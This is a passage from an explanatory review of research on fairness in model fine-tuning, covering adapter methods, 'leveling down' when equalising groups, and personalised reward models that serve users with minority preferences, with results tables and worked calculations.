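| CheXpert, up to 65 and over 65 | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| NIH, up to 65 and over 65 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

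SWiFT had the smallest gap of any method in all four tests and did not lower the ranking score. The last-layer method narrowed the gap for skin tone but slightly widened it for age, so its success on celebrity photos only partly carried over. Even the improved skin models detected melanoma poorly.

The results for finer groups are more useful than the size of the gap for seeing who gained. Across five age groups in CheXpert, the lowest ranking score rose from 0.813 to 0.825 and the highest from 0.885 to 0.893. Across six skin tones, the lowest rose from 0.589 to 0.596 while the highest fell from 0.637 to 0.626. More of the narrowing for skin tone therefore came from the fall in the highest score than from the rise in the lowest, and that rise was well within the variation between runs.

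### Whether adapters widen gaps between groups

Shrinking a model can reduce accuracy most for small groups. A LoRA adapter might do the same, because it can change a model in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, using two image models and two language models of 7 billion parameters. The tasks included judging age and gender from faces and detecting hate speech. They found that LoRA did not consistently widen gaps between groups. With the smaller image model, LoRA was less accurate at judging the age of Black people, but this difference disappeared with the larger one. The adapter's rank, which sets its number of weights, had little effect.

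*The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (Bui and von der Wense, 2024) compares LoRA and another kind of adapter with full fine-tuning on detecting toxic comments and predicting occupations from biographies. Overall performance usually fell by less than a point, but the effects on gaps between groups were mixed. On one set of tweets, LoRA widened the gap for religion by 4.9 points with one model and narrowed the gap for race by 4.7 points with another. Adapters rarely widened gaps that were small in the fully tuned model, but they could widen or narrow large ones considerably.

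Later work mostly agrees that LoRA has no built-in tendency to disadvantage small groups. Sukumaran and colleagues found no systematic harm, and on the bird photos the worst class did better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning for all three networks. *mFARM* (2025) reports that LoRA made clinical language models more accurate with mostly minor changes in fairness. However, it compared them with untuned models, which often gave every patient the same answer.

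Training settings can also create apparent differences between methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts. After the researchers chose a better learning rate for each method, LoRA gained 1.88 points and full fine-tuning lost 0.56, which turned an inconclusive comparison into a clear tie. The study measured overall accuracy, but training settings could also produce differences of a few points between groups.

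These comparisons used one model tuned for everyone, so they provide little direct evidence about giving each group its own adapter. Unlike a shared adapter, a small group's own adapter can't learn about the group from everyone else's data. Even a low-rank adapter can have thousands of weights, compared with 65 for the head in the earlier example. Rank could matter much more if only 200 people supplied the data. Also, the groups in the text studies were mostly the people the text was about, not the model's users.

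The closest work to one adapter per group is by Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*. They fully fine-tuned a copy of a language model on hate-speech examples about each gender or racial group, some with fewer than 150 examples. They then merged the copies into one model,

θ₀ + λ Σ(θ₉ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ₉ is the weights of group *g*'s copy. Compared with one model fine-tuned on everyone's data, the merged model had better fairness scores for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups.

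The researchers also took the weight changes learned from one group's examples and added them to the model fine-tuned on everyone. Adding the changes from examples about men narrowed the gaps between gender groups, while adding those from examples about Native Americans seemed to widen the gaps between racial groups. Tuning on one group can therefore affect others once the weights are merged. The experiment does not show whether the copy tuned on each group worked better for that group, because every group used the same merged model.

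### When equalising helps nobody

As with the joint loss of Dwork and colleagues, too strong a penalty on the gap between groups can make predictions worse for the better-served group without helping the other. Yan and colleagues call this "leveling down" and criticise rival methods for it. In one of their tests on skin images, a method that deletes weights cut the gap in error rates between women and men from 0.031 to 0.018, but also lowered the overall ranking score from 0.788 to 0.691.

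The risk is greatest with separate heads. In the step example, the heads' losses are 0.2 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority, and neither can go lower. With a penalty on the difference, training minimises

0.9*L*₁ + 0.1*L*₂ + λ(*L*₂ − *L*₁) = (0.9 − λ)*L*₁ + (0.1 + λ)*L*₂,

where *L*₁ is the majority's loss and *L*₂ the minority's. If λ is below 0.9, the penalty changes nothing. If λ is above 0.9, training does best by raising the majority's loss to 0.6, which gives the minority nothing. The threshold is the better-served group's share of the data, so if that group were the smaller one, a λ just above 0.1 would be enough to harm it.

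Sukumaran and colleagues reply that their method keeps the original loss, which pushes up every group's performance, and that they never saw all classes become equally bad. Their results support this for the best-served class. But by the arithmetic above, the original loss protects a group only if the penalty is weak enough.

Worst-group training avoids the problem in another way, because raising the majority's loss never lowers the largest loss. When groups share weights, the majority may still lose accuracy, but the worst-served group gains accuracy. On the hair-colour task, for instance, average accuracy fell by 2 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 41. With separate heads, any majority loss between 0.2 and 0.6 leaves the largest loss at 0.6, so the method does nothing to lower the majority's loss within that range. The ordinary loss is the better choice in that case.

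Some people value equal accuracy for its own sake. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appeals to the principle that all patients deserve equally accurate diagnoses. Unequal error rates can also directly harm people who are competing for something, such as a job, because a mistake in one person's favour may keep another from getting it. But nobody benefits when a step-goal app gives someone else a worse goal or when another patient is misdiagnosed.

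The glaucoma study shows why a developer should look at each group's results as well as the gap between groups. Gu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a model on eye images and weighted each group inversely to its size, up to a limit.

| Ethnicity | Accuracy, ordinary LoRA | Accuracy, inverse-size weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic | 53.41% | 53.14% |
| Hispanic | 56.58% | 53.95% |
| Unknown | 52.78% | 52.78% |
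| Gap between best and worst | 3.80 points | 1.17 points |

No group gained from this, though the researchers present it as a 69% reduction in disparity. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell for Hispanic patients, who were the smallest group and already the best served. The percentages are consistent with a test group of 76 Hispanic patients, so the fall amounts to two people in a single run. Gu and colleagues also tried penalising the gap directly. A weak penalty reduced it to 2.10 points, a medium one increased it to 6.04, and a strong one reduced it to 2.01. A single Hispanic patient changes the group's accuracy by 1.3 points, so these swings could easily be chance.

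## Language models tuned to minority preferences

Users of a step-goal app all want an accurate prediction, but users of a language model can want different answers to the same request, such as a brief reply or a thorough one. A model trained on the majority's data can then learn the opposite of what a minority wants, so a minority may gain more from its own tuned model. The best test so far found a large gain, but the developer has to know which users should get the minority's model.

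### How a reward model learns from choices

To find out what people prefer, developers show them two answers to the same request and record which one they choose. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where *r*⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and *r*⁻ the score of the rejected one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the person's actual choice a probability of σ(1) = 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers.

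A personalised reward model also receives information about the user. This can be examples of answers the user liked before, or a user ID, for which the model learns a list of numbers describing that user's taste.

The base-rate problem has no direct counterpart in preference tuning. Every pair contains one preferred and one rejected answer, and adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. Shifting all of a group's scores down, as the diabetes head may have done, therefore would not improve the fit of a reward model tuned on that group.

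Conflicting preferences cause a different problem. Suppose 90% of users prefer detailed answers and 10% prefer brief ones. A model with no information about the user minimizes its average loss by giving the detailed answer a 90% probability of being preferred. Its loss is 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. It also ranks every pair of answers wrongly for the minority, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly.

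In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found this effect with simulated users. They trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were the same size, the model was 70.4% accurate for the group that was the minority in the other tests. Its accuracy for that group fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large. A shortage of data alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so a figure below 50% suggests that the model was applying the majority's taste to the minority.

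### Rare preferences in personalised models

Telling the model who the user is often solves this only partly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) tested three personalised reward models and found all of them less accurate for users with rarer preferences. The paper attributes this to "preference-support imbalance". Common preferences supply more training examples, and those examples agree with one another, so they dominate training even when the model can represent individual tastes.

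The experiments used two datasets with simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scores answers with a personal mixture of ten existing reward models. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who would make the same choices. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

The researchers drew the mixtures from a distribution so lopsided that nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models. The 15 minority users therefore probably share only a few distinct tastes, which makes them unusually easy to serve with one tuned model. Real people with rare tastes may have little in common with one another.

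In the second dataset, DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% a business style, and 5% each an entertainment, literary or plain style. The last three groups form the minority. Each pair contains an answer in the user's favourite style and one in another style, chosen at random.

A model that recognised the styles perfectly but had no information about the user would rank the academic style first, business second and the other three below them. It would be right on about 93% of the majority's pairs and 25% of the minority's. The ordinary reward model was right on 31.5% of the minority's pairs, and two of the personalised models scored about the same, at 30.9% and 33.7%. Those two personalised models had apparently learned very little about individual users.

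### One specialist per group, then one model for everyone

Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, fine-tunes a specialist model for each group as an intermediate step, then trains one model to imitate all the specialists, a technique called distillation.

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's pairs. Most pairs come from the majority, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. For each minority group, copy this model and continue training it on that group's pairs alone.
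3. Run each training pair through the specialist for that user's group, and convert the difference in scores into a probability with σ.
4. Start the final model from one of the minority specialists, and train it on everyone's pairs to match both the users' choices and the specialists' probabilities.

The loss in the last step is

α × Bradley-Terry loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss,

where the distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the specialist's probability and the final model's. If a specialist gives the preferred answer a probability of 75%, the distillation loss pulls the final model towards 75%, while the Bradley-Terry loss pulls it towards 100%. The final model receives the user's ID and some answers the user liked before, but no group label.

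The table compares the method with six others. "Slope" measures how much accuracy depends on support. At a slope of 0.5, a user whose support rate is 10 points lower has an accuracy about 5 points lower.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | Slope | DSP: minority | Majority | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.77 | 31.5% | 78.8% | 0.68 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 0.74 | 30.9% | 77.2% | 0.66 |
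| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 0.80 | 33.7% | 78.2% | 0.64 |
| Personalised model with user IDs | 70.3% | 89.3% | 0.52 | 69.7% | 78.4% | 0.24 |
| The same, with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 0.46 | 69.1% | 79.0% | 0.25 |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 0.47 | 72.7% | 76.4% | 0.17 |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.42 | 74.5% | 78.7% | 0.17 |

In both datasets, PAFO improved on its starting personalised model for both groups. The minority gained 4.7 points on Personal-LLM and 4.8 on DSP. With 20 test pairs per user, the Personal-LLM gain amounts to 14 of the minority's 300 pairs. The DSP gain is more reliable because it amounts to 72 of 1,500 pairs.

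The comparison with reweighting is limited because Zhao and colleagues tried weights of only 1.1 to 1.3 on minority examples, which raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to at most 19%. Giving the two groups equal influence would take a weight of about 5.7. A larger weight might have helped the minority more, though it would probably also have hurt the majority more.

The researchers also prove that imitating the specialists moves the model in roughly the direction that helps every group. The proof assumes that a specialist gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the final model does. Specialists make mistakes, so this assumption will fail on some pairs, and the measured accuracies are better evidence than the proof.

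### How much the specialists gained

To see which steps mattered, Zhao and colleagues tested partial versions of the method.

| Version | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | DSP: minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised model for everyone | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Imitating only the majority specialist | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
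| Further ordinary tuning instead of imitation | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Fine-tuning on the minority's data raised the minority's accuracy by 16.3 points on Personal-LLM and 13.1 on DSP. The final model kept only about 29% of that gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. Separate tuning was therefore by far the best option for the minority, as long as the majority didn't have to use the same model.

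The specialist succeeded with very little data. On Personal-LLM, 15 users supplied 20 training pairs each, or 300 in total, while the low-rank adapter that the researchers tuned probably has millions of weights. By the break-even formula, 300 pairs would be far too few, but here the tuning was brief and started from a model that could already interpret the requests. The mismatch was also large, because the shared model often ranked the wrong answer higher.

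Imitating only the majority's specialist barely helped the minority, as one would expect if the two groups' preferences conflict. Compared with further ordinary tuning, imitating each group's own specialist added 7.1 points for the minority on DSP but only 1.3 on Personal-LLM, or four pairs out of 300.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a developer cannot simply keep the specialists, because group membership is usually unknown when someone uses the model. This is an obstacle for new users, but in their experiments the test data came from the same users as the training data, and the researchers had already sorted those users into groups. A stored group label for each user ID would have been enough to choose the right specialist.

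On Personal-LLM, this would have raised the minority's accuracy from 75.0% to 86.7% and lowered the majority's from 91.1% to 89.3%. On DSP, the minority's accuracy would have risen from 74.5% to 82.7%, and the majority's would have fallen from 78.7% to 78.4%. Storage would not have been much of a problem, since adapters are small. For known users, keeping the specialists looks like the better choice unless a small loss for the majority matters more than a large gain for the minority.

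### Finding a new user's group

Chakraborty and colleagues sort users into groups without any group labels, using expectation-maximisation. They start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that gives that user's recorded choices the highest probability. They then retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat. With 60 simulated users of two types, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. A developer can use the same assignment rule to infer a new user's group from a few choices.

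The number of choices needed to match a new user to a specialist model depends on how different the models are. Suppose a new user from the minority makes some choices, and the developer picks whichever specialist predicts more of them correctly. On Personal-LLM, the minority's specialist is right on 86.7% of such choices and the majority's on 70.3%. If their errors are independent and both models are as accurate for new users as for known ones, the developer will pick the wrong specialist about a quarter of the time after 5 choices and about a tenth after 20. The error rates for majority users are similar.

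With 20 choices, the minority's average accuracy would then be about 85%, still well above the distilled model's 75%. The majority's would be about 88%, 3 points below the distilled model's. Because the majority is much larger, the developer could start everyone on the majority's model and switch users only when the evidence is strong.

This calculation is optimistic for real users, who are less consistent than simulated ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's answers to the same question vary over time, especially when they don't care much about the subject. Preferences can also change, making a stored group label out of date.

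### Giving each user a separate reward model

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of learning preferences, including a separate reward model for each user. In one test, they used a version of Personal-LLM with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. This user's own model captured their preferences, a personalised model that learned from all users at once captured them only partly, and a single model for everyone failed to capture them.

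The jointly trained model still had the best average accuracy, up to 6% better than the separate models, so a developer who chose by the average would have picked a model that served the minority user worse. The dataset has 333,000 examples for only eight users, so the separate models had no serious shortage of data. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a few dozen choices from each person.

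For new users with between 30 and 300 pairs, copying the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network in advance to infer preferences from a few examples, did much better than fine-tuning the shared model on the user's own data. It came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on about 100,000 pairs. But it was the least accurate method for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' test on Personal-LLM, so its performance seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

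Dong and colleagues also found that tuning reward models to individual users lowered the models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, a decline that preference accuracy doesn't measure. A group could get answers it likes better and still be worse off, for example if its reward model had stopped penalising dangerous advice. An audit of the gain from personalisation should therefore include these tests for each group's model.

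Personalisation can offer little benefit when users mostly agree. On a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, each of the five annotators agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and most methods did about equally well with or without personalisation. Developers can calculate these agreement rates before training anything. A shared model is likely to serve a user poorly if they agree with the majority less than half of the time.

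### One language model for conflicting preferences

Even with a good reward model for each group, developers still have to decide what the language model should write. Chakraborty and colleagues train a single language model for everyone, improving it at each step for whichever group gets the lowest reward. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against those of the original model. On one pair of preferences, the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60.0% by the minority's. A model trained with a single reward, on data in which the majority was ten times as large as the minority, won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively.

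Each test used 50 requests, so a difference of a few points means little, but the minority's gain of 15 points is more substantial. In an earlier and smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. If one group wants a short answer and the other a long one, a single answer can only be a compromise. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes this kind of training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

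*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the compromise by stating the user's group in the request, so one model can answer each group differently. The method trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In tests on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, it lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country compared with ordinary training.

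Egypt and Japan apparently needed the most extra weight, judging by the order in which the researchers list the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 questions, and China had the least, with 309, so weighting countries by the inverse of the size of their data would have given Japan the least extra weight. The researchers also treated the most popular answer in each country as the correct one, so the model is still trained to disregard the views of people in Japan who disagree with most others there.

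*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to score answers during training. The usual method samples several answers to one request and rewards those that score above the batch average. The new method compares each answer's score with the past average for users with similar preferences. Suppose answers for a minority group have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new batch scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The usual method discourages the three answers at 0.5 because they fall below the batch average of 0.525, even though they are above the group's past average. The new method gives each of them a value of (0.5 − 0.3)/0.2 = +1 and encourages them.

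This raised accuracy in predicting which film a user would watch next from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 points. The worst-served cluster probably gained, but the size of the gain is uncertain because elsewhere in the article the two accuracies are 63.8% and 65.8%. Variational preference learning reached a similar average, 75.3%, but widened the gap to 23.2 points. When Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, their method's advantage disappeared, so the advantage depends on clusters that reflect real differences in taste.

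Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, work with demographic groups instead. They train a reward model under a constraint that keeps the probabilities it assigns to people's actual choices similar across groups. The guarantee weakens as the smallest group shrinks, because part of the error it allows is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples from that group. With a hundred examples instead of ten thousand, this part is ten times as large.

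In tests, the constraint reduced stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. With one language model, the bias score fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the definition of fairness. This result is useful, but it concerns how the model treats the people mentioned in a question, so it doesn't show that users from small groups got answers closer to what they wanted.

### Adapters for different cultures

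*CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to training one adapter per community. Sun, Wang and colleagues argue that a single set of weights tends to settle on an average of conflicting values, which may suit nobody. Their system has eight low-rank adapters and a router that picks two based on the request and a short description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist from Thailand. No culture has its own adapter, but similar users can share one, so a small community can benefit from data from similar communities.

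Using one language model, the system predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey with 50.5% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for full fine-tuning of the same model on everyone's data. The system also beat one whose router received only the text, even when it had fewer trainable weights than that system. This suggests that information about the user helped, and that the gain didn't come just from having several adapters. But these accuracies are averages over all users, so they don't show whether predictions improved for people from the least represented cultures.

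The router needs the user's profile every time, so unknown group membership is a problem here too. Someone who leaves out their religion or country may get the wrong adapters. The profile also describes a person's background, while the model has to predict that person's own values, and two Buddhists from Thailand can hold different values. Even without tuning, telling a model who the user is can change how well it works. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) found this by comparing accuracy and safety across 31 stated identities.
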